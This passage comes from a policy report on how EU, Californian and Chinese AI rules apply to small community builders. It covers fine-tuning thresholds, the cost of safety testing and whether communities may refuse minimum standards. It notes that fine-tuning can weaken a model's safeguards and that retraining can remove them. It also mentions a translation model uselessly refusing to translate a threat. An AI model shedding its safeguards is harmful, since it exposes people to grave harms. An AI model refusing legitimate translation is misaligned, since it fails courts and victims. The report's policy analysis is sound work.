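Someone who only fine-tunes a model will rarely have even the lighter duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, those duties apply when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A community that retrained all of Apertus would need about 5 trillion more tokens to pass that threshold, far more than the Hula project could collect.

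The duties depend on use as well as size. A chatbot must disclose that it is a machine (Article 50). A system that helps decide who gets a job, a school place or public benefits may count as high-risk, which brings much stricter rules even if the model is open.

The Commission's guidelines don't count a licence as open if it bans commercial use or requires a separate commercial licence. A builder large enough to have duties under the Act would therefore face more paperwork if it protected its community with a stewardship licence like Esethu than if it released the model under an open licence.

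California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. So neither law sets a minimum standard for what a typical small builder's chatbot says. China's rule on "socialist core values" does, but a binding minimum can itself be the problem.

### Can small builders afford to test, and may they refuse?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a builder who starts from a safe base model still has to test the result. The institutes' full set has 699 prompts per language. If a speaker took five minutes to translate each prompt and two minutes to judge each answer, the work would take about 82 hours and cost about $1,470 at $18 an hour, the rate in both Southeast Asian projects. Testing a later version would cost about $420, because the translations would already exist.

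A small organisation could probably raise that, though a WhatsApp group might not. It would also have to find someone willing to read hundreds of requests about violence and crime. One judge per language is too few for disputed cases, and the set contains no requests about local harms, so the community would have to write those itself. Public funders could reasonably pay for both, since they already pay for the models.

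The safety tests should also suit what each system does. A speech recogniser like Te Hiku's has to transcribe a threat accurately, and a translation model that refused to translate one would be useless to a court or a victim. Most of the minimum standards make sense only for chatbots and other systems that give advice.

A community can already refuse the minimum by retraining an open model, and the main consequences would come from funders, app stores or companies that host models. Whether it should refuse depends on what it objects to. It has a strong case against tests that penalize its ordinary speech, or a list it had no part in writing. Its case is much weaker if it wants its chatbot to help someone plan a murder, because the victim never agreed to that. A community that distrusts the institutes could write its own tests for the same few grave harms, have some of the people most at risk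 help write them, and publish the results so that outsiders can check them.
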